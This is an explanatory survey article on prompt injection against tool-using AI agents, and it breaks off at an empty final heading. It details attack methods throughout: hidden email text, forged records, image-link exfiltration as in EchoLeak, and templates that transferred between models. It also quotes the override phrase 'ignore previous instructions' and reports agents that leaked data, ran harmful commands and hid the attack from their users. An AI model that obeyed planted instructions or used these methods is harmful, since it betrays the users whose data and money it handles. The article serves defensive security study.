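# Prompt injection through tool outputs, and the risks of agents that change their own toolsets

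## How a tool-using agent reads, decides and acts

Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a large language model. The attacker writes text that ends up in the model's input, and the model follows it as if it were a genuine instruction. In a chatbot, this usually produces a bad answer. An agent can do more harm because it can use tools, which are functions that search the web, send email, edit files or run commands. Ordinary software runs the agent's language model in a loop, so the model can call tools and read what they return. A sentence on a stranger's web page may then lead the agent to send private files to that stranger. Some agents can also install tools or write new ones, so a single injection may leave a harmful tool in place after the task ends.

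The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit, ranked prompt injection first in its 2023 list of risks for language model applications. The 2026 edition, cited in the attack survey *SoK* (2026), also ranks it first. In May 2026 the cyber security agencies of the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada and New Zealand issued joint guidance on agents. According to Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems*, the agencies warned that agents inherit this weakness from their underlying models, and that outside data sources, third-party tools and memory give attackers new ways in.

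### One turn of the agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop for Codex CLI, an OpenAI coding agent that works on the user's own computer. The software around the model, called the harness, first assembles an input, which starts with a system message from OpenAI's server, the tool definitions, and general instructions for the model in use. It then has a description of the files and network access open to the agent's commands, any standing instructions from the user, the name of the current folder and, at the end, the user's request.

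A model reads a tool definition as text, consisting of a name, a sentence or two on what the tool does, and a list of arguments. Codex CLI includes a shell tool, which runs commands, and adds any tools the user has connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to servers that offer tools. Anthropic's API builds a special system prompt from tool definitions, according to the company's *Define tools*. Claude, Anthropic's model, receives the description of a developer's own tool and later the result, but never the tool's code, according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*.

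The parts become one text, which software converts into tokens, whole numbers that each stand for a word or a piece of one. The model then produces new tokens, which form either an answer for the user or a request for a tool call. In Bolin's example, the user wants an architecture diagram in a project's README file, and the model first requests a shell command to print that file. The request is only text in a fixed format. "The model never runs anything on its own," Anthropic writes. The harness runs the command and receives the contents of the file.

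The harness then appends the request and the file's contents to the input and sends it all back to the model. The old input is an exact prefix of the new one so that, as Bolin explains, the server can reuse its earlier computation. The cycle repeats, possibly hundreds of times, until the model writes a message to the user. If the user replies, the harness sends the history along with the reply. A web page that the agent opened at the third step is therefore still in the input at the thirtieth, unless the harness has replaced the history with something shorter, as Codex does once the text passes a set length.

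Anthropic describes the harness's role as a simple loop that runs the requested tool and continues as long as the model's response ends in a tool call. Developers can add checks, but the loop itself has no step that establishes why the model made the call or whose words prompted it.

### Instructions and data in one sequence

OpenAI's documentation of harmony, the text format of its open-weight gpt-oss models, shows what the finished input looks like. Special tokens mark where each message begins and ends, and a short header gives its role: system, developer, user, assistant (the model's own output) or tool. In one example, a user asks about the weather in San Francisco, the model calls a weather function, and the function returns "sunny" and a temperature of 20. Everything from the system message to the weather report forms a single string, and only the headers identify the report as coming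 from a tool and the question as coming from a person.

OpenAI ranks the roles, with system at the top and tool at the bottom, and the model should follow the higher role when instructions conflict. The model learns this ranking in training. No separate program compares ranks before the model produces each token, the way an operating system checks a file's permissions before opening it. The designers can't simply stop low-ranked text from influencing the output, because the agent opens a web page so that the page will influence what it does next.

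*An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that typical agents share this design and that an attacker can weaken or bypass the markers by wording the content cleverly. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly describes delimiters, role labels and warnings as good engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

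Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested directly how a model uses role labels in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role labels and trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activations which label a passage had. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only from the trace of the label. They then ran it on a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open models. The model's private reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with the correct labels, 83% with every label removed, and 85% with the whole conversation labeled as user text. In this test, the score depended on the style of the text and hardly at all on the label.

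Ye and colleagues found the same pattern beyond the gardening chat, which would be weak evidence alone as a single chat with one model. In one model, text written like a user's message but labeled as tool output registered as 87.6% user and 9.3% tool. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier found the least confusion about roles to 70% where it found the most. The last result is a correlation, but it fits the view that the model goes by how a passage sounds, which an attacker can choose, rather than by its label, which only the provider controls.

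### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

In September 2022 Riley Goodside published examples in which he asked GPT-3, an OpenAI model, to translate a text containing an instruction to ignore the request and output something else. GPT-3 followed the instruction in the text, even after Goodside added a warning that the text might contain such tricks. A day later the software developer Simon Willison proposed the term "prompt injection", by analogy with SQL injection. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, pointed out that developers were building products the same way, by joining their own instructions to whatever a user typed.

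Web developers had made this mistake before with SQL, the language programs use to give commands to databases. Suppose a program looks up a user by joining a fixed command to the name a visitor types into a form. The visitor can type a quotation mark, which closes the name early, and then another command, which the database will run. In Willison's example, the extra command deletes the table of users. The standard protection is the parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with a placeholder and supplies the name separately. The database settles the command's structure before it handles the name, so it treats whatever the visitor typed only as a name.

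Willison at first hoped for something similar in language models, with one slot for instructions and another for data. A reader told him that OpenAI already had a model with these two slots, and that injection through the data slot still worked. By April 2023 he had added a note to his post saying that the idea looked "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on current architectures.

The fullest official case for that pessimism is *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on 8 December 2025. Its author is the centre's technical director for platforms research, who signs as David C. He argues that in SQL injection, and in related attacks on browsers and computer memory, the machine already processes instructions and data differently. Developers had let the two mix, and the fix enforces the existing distinction.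 A language model has no such distinction to enforce, because "there is only ever 'next token'". In his account, filters that look for attacks, training that favours genuine instructions and markers around untrusted text all try to add the distinction to a technology that lacks it. These measures can make attacks less likely, but he sees "a good chance" that prompt injection will never have a proper fix like the one for SQL injection.

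David C calls the comparison with SQL injection dangerous because security staff who know that attack expect a single remedy and may buy a product that claims to be one. Attacks on databases peaked around 2010, when websites everywhere depended on SQL and few had protected themselves. He fears a similar wave as companies build language models into most of their software.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a parser can tell a command from a value in SQL because SQL has a grammar, whereas natural language has no grammar that separates instructions from other text. It concludes that any separation has to come from outside the model. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) goes further and offers a proof that perfect prevention is mathematically impossible in models that map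 instructions and data into the same vector space. The proof covers only architectures without enforced separation, so it does not rule out a future design that has it. Because the proof concerns only perfect prevention, it also leaves open how rare successful attacks could become.

*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) is more hopeful about such a design, which might use special tokens to mark the limits of trust or separate channels for instructions and data. But it argues that developers would still have to decide who may do what, just as access control stayed hard on the web after parameterised queries became universal.

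The harder part of the problem may be that people want an agent to act on what it reads. A database can match the name in a query without understanding it, but an agent that reads an email saying a meeting has moved to Tuesday should change its plans. It should use that fact and ignore any instruction that comes with it, even though both can appear in the same sentence.

### The confused deputy

David C suggests a different comparison, to a problem that the operating-system designer Norm Hardy described in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). It arose at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, the program that translates source code for the machine, had permission to write in its own system folder because it kept usage statistics there. Anyone who ran the compiler could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which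 was in the same folder, and the operating system let the compiler overwrite it because the compiler had permission to write there.

A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using authority they lack themselves. Hardy traced the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority, its own licence and the permissions of whoever ran it, with no way to specify which one to use for a given file. His solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. Users would have to pass the compiler a capability for any file they wanted it to write to, so they could not direct it to a file they had no right to change.

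Similarly, an agent with access to a mailbox holds the user's authority and reads text from people who hold none. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies because he thinks classical confused deputies can be fixed and language models cannot. Hardy's case suggests why. At Tymshare, one file name was fixed in the compiler's code and the user typed the other, so an engineer could attach a different permission to each. But a model generates a tool call from the whole token sequence, so a plain harness cannot determine which sentence caused it.

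David C therefore advises developers to limit what the system can do through safeguards that do not depend on a model, and perhaps not to use a language model where the remaining risk is unacceptable. In August 2026 the NCSC urged sandboxing, oversight and tight access controls for autonomous agents (Mascellino, 2026, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*).

### Direct and indirect injection

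In direct prompt injection, the attacker writes to the model himself, and the victim is usually whoever runs the service. An early case came within days of the term being coined. On 15 September 2022, a recruitment start-up released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work, and people soon got it to repeat its instructions and make threats. The next day, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection and many other exploits but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection".

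In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions into something the system will later read on behalf of somebody else, without interacting with the system directly. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve it.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, named indirect prompt injection and were the first to study it systematically. They hid instructions in a web page where a human reader would not see them, then opened the page beside Bing Chat, Microsoft's assistant, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. Bing Chat tried to get the user to reveal their real name and follow a link that would send it to the attacker. The hidden instructions told it to persuade the user without raising suspicion but did not specify how. Microsoft's filters blocked such prompts when a user typed them, but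 not when they came from a web page.

They also built mock applications on GPT-4 with tools for search, email, an address book and memory. In one, an email caused the assistant to forward the same malicious text to the user's contacts. In another, the assistant saved part of the attack to its notes, and reading them after a reset put it back under the attacker's control. These demonstrations used prepared content and models that developers have long since replaced, and they reported no success rates. The attack on a code-completion tool was much less effective inside larger programs. The work's lasting contribution is its account of who can attack whom.

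### What the attacker controls

In the standard threat model for indirect injection, the attacker controls some of the content the agent will read and nothing else. The attacker may own a website, send an email or a calendar invitation, or edit a project's public documentation, but cannot change the model's weights, the system prompt or the harness's code, or type as the user. The user is honest and has made an ordinary request, and the harness works as its developers intended.

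This leaves open how much the attacker knows and how many attempts he gets. In their tests of forged text, Ye and colleagues gave him no access to the model's internals and only one attempt, which are demanding conditions for an attacker. A determined attacker may design the text against a particular defence, which researchers call an adaptive attack. Tuning an attack against a live system can leave traces, so David C recommends logging failed tool calls. He also advises developers to assume that a successful attack could do as much harm as giving the attacker direct access to the agent's tools.

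This model does not cover attackers who can alter the software around the agent. One such attack came in July 2025, when an update to Amazon Q, a coding assistant, added a prompt that told the agent to delete files and shut down servers, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* (2026). In another case from the same article, which does fit the model, a coding assistant read a documentation page with hidden instructions, then sent pieces of the user's code and data about an Amazon cloud access key to an outside address. The assistant's default settings listed the service at that address as an approved destination.

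## How text in a tool's output takes control of an agent

An attacker who can only write in places that an agent reads needs several things to happen before he gains anything. Suppose a company gives its bookkeeper an assistant with tools to search and open messages in her inbox, search and open the company's files, and send email from her account. She asks the assistant which invoices are due this week. One of the unread messages is an invoice from an attacker who wants a copy of the company's bank statement.

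### A planted invoice, stage by stage

The attacker can plant the text with a single email. He doesn't need the bookkeeper's password, and she doesn't need to open the message. The email has an invoice number, an amount and a due date, plus a few sentences that present sending him the latest bank statement as a normal part of processing the invoice. He can hide those sentences from people by setting them in tiny type or in white on a white background. Her mail program then displays an ordinary invoice, but a tool that extracts the message's text for the model also passes on the hidden sentences. Gibney tested this kind of hiding in a laboratory for the security company Forcepoint, which published the results in August 2026 as *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*. The hidden text took over the email summariser, which had no defences, in every run.

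The email has no effect until the agent retrieves it, so the attacker writes a message that an ordinary request is likely to bring up. Here, the bookkeeper's question leads the model to request a search for invoices. The harness runs the search and returns the planted email along with genuine ones.

The email's text is now in the model's input, below the bookkeeper's question. Given the role confusion that Ye and colleagues measured, the model may treat the attacker's sentences as part of its job. The attack can work even if the model also answers her question. *MobileProbe* (2026) describes an attack in which a user asks an agent on a phone to confirm a meeting by email. The attacker has added a passage to the sender's email that gives a new contact number and asks for a second confirmation by text message. When the attack works, the agent replies to the email as asked and also texts the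 meeting time to the attacker's number.

In the bookkeeper's case, the model writes two tool calls in the usual format. One finds the bank statement in the file store, and the other emails it to the address in the planted message. The harness runs both. Neither call breaks an access rule, because the agent, a confused deputy, acts with the bookkeeper's authority.

The data leaves when the mail server accepts the outgoing message. Until then, someone could repair everything by deleting an email and restarting the agent.

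The agent still has to answer the bookkeeper. The attacker can include a request not to mention his message, in which case she gets only a list of the invoices due this week, which may be entirely correct. Her sent folder and the harness's log both hold a trace of the theft, but a correct answer gives her no reason to check either.

An attack can fail at any of these points. A spam filter may catch the email, the search may not return it, or the model may ignore the planted sentences, as recent models usually do with cruder attacks.

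### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three capabilities that together make this kind of theft possible: access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker can influence, and a way to communicate with the outside world. The bookkeeper's assistant has all three, through its file store, inbox and send-mail tool. Removing any one of them stops the theft, but each removal limits the assistant in a different way.

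An attacker can steal little through an assistant that has no access to private data. The company could give the assistant a separate mailbox for supplier invoices and no access to the file store. The model might still follow the planted sentences, but it would find no bank statement to send, and the attacker could get at most what other suppliers had written. However, the assistant could no longer compare an invoice with the contract in the bookkeeper's files.

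The harness could block untrusted content by passing on only messages from colleagues. The planted email would then not reach the model, and the assistant could keep its other tools. But suppliers are outsiders, so the assistant could no longer answer the question about invoices. The rule is also hard to enforce, because a colleague may forward the attacker's email or save it in a shared folder.

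If the model has no way to send data out, it can still read the planted sentences and open the bank statement, but it can't leak what it finds. This is the least disruptive change here, since the bookkeeper can send her own email. However, it is hard to find every route by which data can leave. Willison points out that a tool can leak data whenever it can make a web request, load an image or give the user a link to click, because the web address can contain the data.

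Most companies have also responded by blocking the routes by which data gets out. Willison lists fourteen earlier cases of this kind in commercial products, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to OpenAI's Operator in February 2025, and writes that the makers fixed almost all of them promptly, usually in this way. These fixes don't make the model less likely to follow planted text, and they don't protect users who assemble their own agent from tools made by different companies, as MCP encourages them to do. GitHub's official MCP server supplied all three capabilities by itself, since it could read public comments by strangers, read private code and publish changes.

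The trifecta covers only data theft. An agent that can delete files or make payments can do damage without access to private data or a way to send it out. In another *MobileProbe* case, a user asks for one set of temporary tattoos, and text in the product description leads the agent to order two. Likewise, a bookkeeper's assistant with no send-mail tool could still report a false amount due.

### EchoLeak: an exit through an image

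Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using an employee's email and company files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a way to get data out of it, even though it had no tool for sending email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack, which the public register of security flaws lists as CVE-2025-32711. Like the planted invoice, the attack started with an email from a stranger.

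Microsoft ran a classifier over incoming text to catch injected instructions. Researchers got past it with an email worded as a request to the employee who received it, with no mention of an AI system. When the employee later asked Copilot a work question, its search could place the email in the model's input next to internal documents. The model then put sensitive details from those documents into a web address in its answer.

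Copilot had a filter that removed outside links from answers, but it recognised only the most common way of writing a link. The researchers used a variant that puts the address on a separate line. An employee would still have had to click the link, so they made the address the location of an image, which the chat window loads automatically. The window loaded images only from approved domains, but these included a Microsoft Teams preview service that would fetch any address it received. The request, with the data in it, therefore reached the attacker's server through Microsoft's own service. The email also contained an instruction not to refer to it, supposedly for compliance reasons.

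Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May 2025 and published an advisory on 11 June. It rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers, so EchoLeak is evidence only that the theft was possible in a widely used product.

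Willison's list makes it hard to accept Reddy and Gujral's claim that EchoLeak was the first known case of prompt injection that got data out of a production system. *Trust No AI* (2024) also describes an earlier flaw in the same product, which a researcher found in February 2024. A phishing email caused Copilot to search the user's inbox and hide what it found in a link, but the user had to click the link, which EchoLeak did not require.

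A related attack, ShadowLeak, worked on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. Hidden text in an email led the agent to collect sensitive data from the inbox and open a web address containing that data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that the request came from the service's servers, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring software might have no record of it. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI had fixed it by early August, again with no sign of a campaign against the public.

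### Agent data injection: forged facts in place of orders

In all these attacks, the model carries out a request that somebody planted. Developers have trained recent models to ignore such requests in tool outputs, and many other defences have the same aim. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim et al., 2026) describes an attack that needs no planted request. The attacker forges a fact that the agent relies on, and the agent continues to do what the user asked.

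The attack is possible because a tool's output often mixes facts that the tool supplies with text that anyone can write. When a mail tool returns an email, the mail service has filled in the sender's address, but the sender wrote the subject and the body. Choi and colleagues call the address trusted data and the subject and body untrusted data. In their formal definition, an ordinary injection makes the model's output nearly the same as if the attacker's text had been among the user's instructions, while agent data injection makes it nearly the same as if that text had been among the trusted data.

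Suppose the bookkeeper asks her assistant to send the bank statement to the auditor, at the address that Alice, the finance director, emailed to her. The attacker emails another invoice, with text in the body that looks like the end of that email and the start of a second one, from Alice, giving a new address for the auditor. The mail tool returns a single email, but the model interprets it as two. It takes the auditor's address from the forged email and sends the statement there. A check on whether the agent kept to its task would not detect the attack.

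#### Why a parser is not fooled

Mail tools commonly return emails in JSON, a format that puts quotation marks around each value. If the attacker types a quotation mark in his email, the tool adds a backslash before it, which makes it an ordinary character in the body. A parser, a program that splits structured text into its parts by fixed rules, therefore always finds one email. The same kind of precaution works against SQL injection, where an attack succeeds only if the attacker's characters match the format exactly.

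A model learns from examples what the boundary between two emails usually looks like, and an escaped quotation mark looks much like a real one. With OpenAI's GPT-5.2, imitation records that used escaped marks succeeded in 41.8% of attempts. Records with dollar signs in place of quotation marks, which no JSON parser would accept, still succeeded in 38.8%. The overall shape mattered more than the exact character. Across six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, complete forged records worked in 31.3% to 43.3% of cases, compared with 11.8% to 20.0% for forged fields that did not form a valid record.

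A tool could delete every character that resembles a boundary, but that would damage the web addresses and file paths that users need the agent to read.

#### Tests on browser and coding agents

Choi and colleagues tried the method on products that people already use. A browser agent typically gets a simplified, numbered list of the buttons and text on a page. The model chooses a number, and the harness clicks the matching item. The researchers wrote a product review containing a fake entry for a "Read More" button, with the same number as the shop's real "Buy Now" button. An agent summarising reviews chose "Read More", and the harness clicked "Buy Now".

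This attack worked against Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and Nanobrowser, which number items in order, so the attacker can predict the number he needs. It failed against OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, which gives each item a random identifier. Claude in Chrome asked the user to approve the click, but the approval message didn't identify the item.

Two more attacks worked on the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. In one, a developer tells the agent to apply only the fix that a project's maintainer has recommended in a discussion on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. An outsider posts a comment containing text made to look like a separate comment from the maintainer, which gives a harmful command as the fix. The agent runs the command on the developer's computer.

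The other attack forges the result of an earlier tool call. A developer asks the agent to review a proposed change to a program and merge it if the code is safe. The attacker's description of the change includes a fake record of a tool call, as if the agent had already fetched the code and received a harmless version. The agent reviews the fake code and merges the real, malicious code without having read it.

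By default, all three coding agents ask for approval before running a command. In these attacks, the explanation shown with the request repeated the model's mistake, such as the false claim that the maintainer had recommended the fix, so a careful user had a reason to approve it.

The attacker needs to know the format in which the agent receives its data, and can often learn it by running the same agent on their own computer. The company's servers assemble the record of tool calls, so Choi and colleagues had to get the models to reveal its format, and they note that this may not always succeed.

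The researchers also compared both kinds of injection in a simulated office, using an agent built on GPT-5.2. Planted instructions succeeded in 0.2% of 935 attempts, while forged data succeeded in 49.1% of 108 attempts. The instructions came from an existing public test set and the forgeries were new, which probably explains some of the gap, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that training a model to refuse planted instructions gives it little protection against forged data. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports, but Nanobrowser's developers had not replied by publication.

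### What people have planted on the open web

Researchers carried out EchoLeak, ShadowLeak and the data injection tests. To find injections that others had put on the web, Google searched several monthly snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive with 2 to 3 billion web pages per snapshot. It looked for phrases typical of injections, used its Gemini model to sort the matches and had people check what remained. In April 2026, Google reported that malicious injections had risen by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It gave no counts, so the rise may come from a small number of pages.

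Most of the injections Google found were crude. Many site owners were playing pranks on AI assistants, promoting their own business in AI summaries or trying to keep AI agents away. Only a few injections were meant to steal data, and the example Google published was a site owner's experiment. Other injections were meant to delete the files on the user's computer, but Google thought they were unlikely to work. Google saw no significant use of more advanced methods that researchers published in 2025.

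Forcepoint's report came out in the same week, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes hidden text with instructions to send $5,000 through PayPal, reveal a secret key or visit a site's administration page. One site's owner hid a request for a poem about corn, and another wanted summaries of his page to contain the word "cows". The text asking for the secret key also mentions a "flag", the term for the prize in hacking contests, so it may have been part of a puzzle.

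Sewani saw the same wording on several sites and inferred organised tooling, whereas Google mostly saw individuals running experiments. A larger scan better supports Google's reading. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 crawl, added matches from two other search services and confirmed 15,387 injections. 54 templates accounted for 95% of them, but the most common one only asks for random numbers. Site operators had placed 78% of the injections on their own sites, often to stop AI systems from reusing their content or to expose bots. Only 13 injections were meant to extract data. In tests on 13 models, at most 8% of attempts worked.

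All three searches relied on known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", which biases them towards crude attacks. They would have missed the EchoLeak email, whose writers avoided such wording to get past a filter, and they would also miss a forged sender's name, which contains no instruction. A crawl of public pages also leaves out private email. The scans are therefore good evidence that careless injections are common and mostly harmless, but weak evidence about how often skilled attackers target particular companies.

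More recent reports include attacks with a clearer criminal purpose. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, from July 2026, describes a website posing as software documentation. Its makers filled it with search terms so that a coding agent looking for help would find it. Hidden text presented buying a $3 licence key as the fix for an error. In Zscaler's tests, which used no real money, 4 of 26 models made the payment, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

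SC Media reported that the scammers' cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but not for the amount the site requested. There is therefore no proof that an agent ever paid them. The site also asked human visitors for money.

A second site in Zscaler's report impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained hidden text describing the site as the authoritative source. None of the 26 models accepted the fake site when the test included the real one. When the test did not include the real site, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each accepted the fake one in one of the tests.

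Jokes still appeared alongside the scams. In October 2026, IlSoftware.it's *Un sito può dare ordini nascosti agli agenti AI* reported that the research group Signals Corps had scanned 217 million web server responses and found messages to AI systems on nearly 8,000 sites. The messages were in response headers, which browsers don't display, and one message asked for the answer "meow".

The same month, TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reported an attack that the security firm Forever Security had stopped on a customer's computer. Someone had planted a file in the downloads folder under the name that coding agents look for when they load a project's standing instructions. The file contained instructions, written like engineering notes, to install malware and send out login tokens. Forever Security reproduced the attack on Codex and Claude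 Code. It could not establish how the file reached the computer, but suspected that a compromised website had made the browser download it.

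## How often the attacks succeed

Researchers measure prompt injection by running an agent in a simulated office or shop with two tasks. The user task is a legitimate request, such as the bookkeeper's question about this week's invoices. The injected task is what the attacker wants, such as having the bank statement sent to him, and the researchers plant it in something the agent will read. They then check which tasks the agent carried out.

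### What the tests count

Most tests report three numbers, which *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines as follows. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it. Utility under attack is the share it completes when the injected text is present. The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the agent carries out the injected task.

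A low attack success rate can mean that the agent is bad at completing tasks in general. In Li and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B each carried out the injected task in 11.9% of cases. But without an attack, Claude completed 60% of the user tasks and Llama completed only 10%. With one defence, CaMeL, the attack success rate was zero because the agent completed no tasks.

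Utility under attack measures the share of user tasks an agent still completes when attacked. An agent built on GPT-4o with a filter called PromptGuard2 completed 60% of user tasks normally but 20.8% under attack. When the filter detects an injection, it discards the whole tool output, including the facts that the agent needed. This loss of utility would be enough for an attacker who only wants to stop the agent from working, but the attack success rate doesn't count it.

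The definition of success also varies between tests. Most count any case in which the agent carries out the injected task. In a contest that Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran for *The Attacker Moves Second*, the agent also had to complete the user's task. Rates from different tests are therefore hard to compare. The same paper also describes attacks that broke defences with reported attack success rates near zero.

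### From InjecAgent to AgentDyn

Two benchmarks from 2024 set the pattern for later tests. InjecAgent, by Zhan, Liang and colleagues, tests a single step, which is whether the agent calls the tool the attacker wants after reading a planted instruction. The agent has two tools on average. AgentDojo, by Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, tests the agent on whole tasks in simulated email, banking, travel and workplace-chat applications. Its first version had 97 user tasks, which the researchers combined with injected tasks to make 629 security cases.

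For models of that period, the success rate depended heavily on the attacker's wording. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Will the User Ever Know?*, tested several attacks using a later, 949-case version of AgentDojo. Against GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, a bare instruction succeeded in 3.5% of cases and InjecAgent's imitation of a system notice in 4.0%. AgentDojo's own attack, which presents the instruction as an urgent message from the user, succeeded in 19.6%. A success rate for a model therefore means little unless the attack is also named.

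Li and colleagues built AgentDyn because they thought AgentDojo made defences look better than they were. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something, so a defence can score well by holding the agent to its first plan. The outside content also contains few helpful instructions, which means a defence can ignore every instruction it finds there with little effect on its score. Real agents need to follow some instructions in outside content, such as a shop's request to log in before paying.

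AgentDyn has 60 user tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life. Each task requires the agent to replan and contains at least one helpful instruction that the agent must follow to finish. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo. Li and colleagues combined them with 28 injected tasks to make 560 cases. They put the injections where an outsider could plausibly write, such as in an advertising banner rather than in the main text of someone else's website.

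With no defence, GPT-4o carried out the injected task in 37.8% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 20.6%. Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama that Meta trained to resist injection, did so in 1.9% of cases on AgentDojo and 9.0% on AgentDyn. Almost all of the ten defences tested either let too many attacks through or stopped the agent from doing much of its work.

These rates come from one attack template, the urgent message from AgentDojo. Li and colleagues focused on older models because they suspected that developers had trained newer ones on that template. They also told the agents to finish every task without asking the user for confirmation, which removed a check that some products have. AgentDyn is therefore better evidence of how much defences reduce the work agents complete than of how often a skilled attacker would succeed today.

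### Competitions with human attackers

Public competitions simulate a skilled attacker more closely, because participants can invent new attacks and revise the ones that fail. Gray Swan, a security company, has run several. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one held in March and April 2025, which tested 22 models and had sponsors including the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Participants could attack by chat as well as by indirect injection.

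A later contest, with a prize pool of $40,000, covered only indirect injection. In it, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). Each contestant controlled one piece of outside text, such as an email or a comment in a code project. Contestants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. In most scenarios, the agent's final reply also had to conceal the attack from the user. Software checked the agent's actions, and a language model judged the reply.

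Contestants succeeded in 8,648 attempts, about 3% of the total. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and against Gemini in all 37. The rate was 4.8% for agents that used tools such as email or home controls and 2.5% for coding agents.

Some features of the contest raised these rates and others lowered them. Contestants knew more than most real attackers would. Most of the models also ran with reasoning off, which may have made them easier to attack. When Dziemian and colleagues later reran successful attacks on both versions of one model, Kimi K2, 35% worked with reasoning off and 30% with it on. But the rates are averages over all attempts, including every beginner's failed experiments, whereas a criminal would reuse whatever had worked best.

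Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Of these, 2.5% worked on Opus 4.5 and 53% on Qwen3 VL, an open model from Alibaba. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 transferred especially well, with success rates of 44% to 81% on the other models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who doesn't know which model the victim uses would therefore do best to develop the attack against the most resistant model available.

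An attacker may not need to write much new text. One template, which presented the conversation as a simulation with a control panel, worked, with small changes, in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models.

Automated attackers may already do better than the contestants. OpenAI trained a model, GPT-Red, to find injections, then tested it against GPT-5.1 in a copy of this contest. OpenAI reports that it succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for people. GPT-Red had trained on different scenarios, so it hadn't simply learned the answers. OpenAI was testing its own system, but it had little to gain from making GPT-5.1 look weak.

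### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

An attacker whose email fails can send another one. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances of the next. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so all of *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The probability that at least one succeeds is

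1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

With *p* = 1% and *k* = 100, this comes to 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. An attacker who tries 100 times is more likely than not to succeed at least once, even though the model resists 99% of attacks. At *p* = 0.2%, the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts is still 18%.

Real attempts aren't independent. In a Gray Swan benchmark, strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If the attempts were independent, the rates would be 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred.

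The likely reason is that 4.7% is an average over easy and hard cases. For example, if each attempt has a 2% chance of success in half of all scenarios and no chance in the other half, the average success rate is 1%. For a hundred attempts, the formula gives a 63% chance of at least one success, but the attacker would succeed in only 43% of scenarios, because repeated attempts don't help in the other half. The formula gives too high a figure whenever the success rate varies between scenarios.

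The estimate is too low if the attacker learns from failed attempts. Dziemian and colleagues found that the number of successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so contestants showed no sign of running out of ideas.

An attacker with many targets needs only one attempt on each. If he sends 10,000 companies an invoice containing malicious instructions, and each company's assistant has a 0.2% chance of following them, he can expect about 20 thefts.

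### Rates for the newest models

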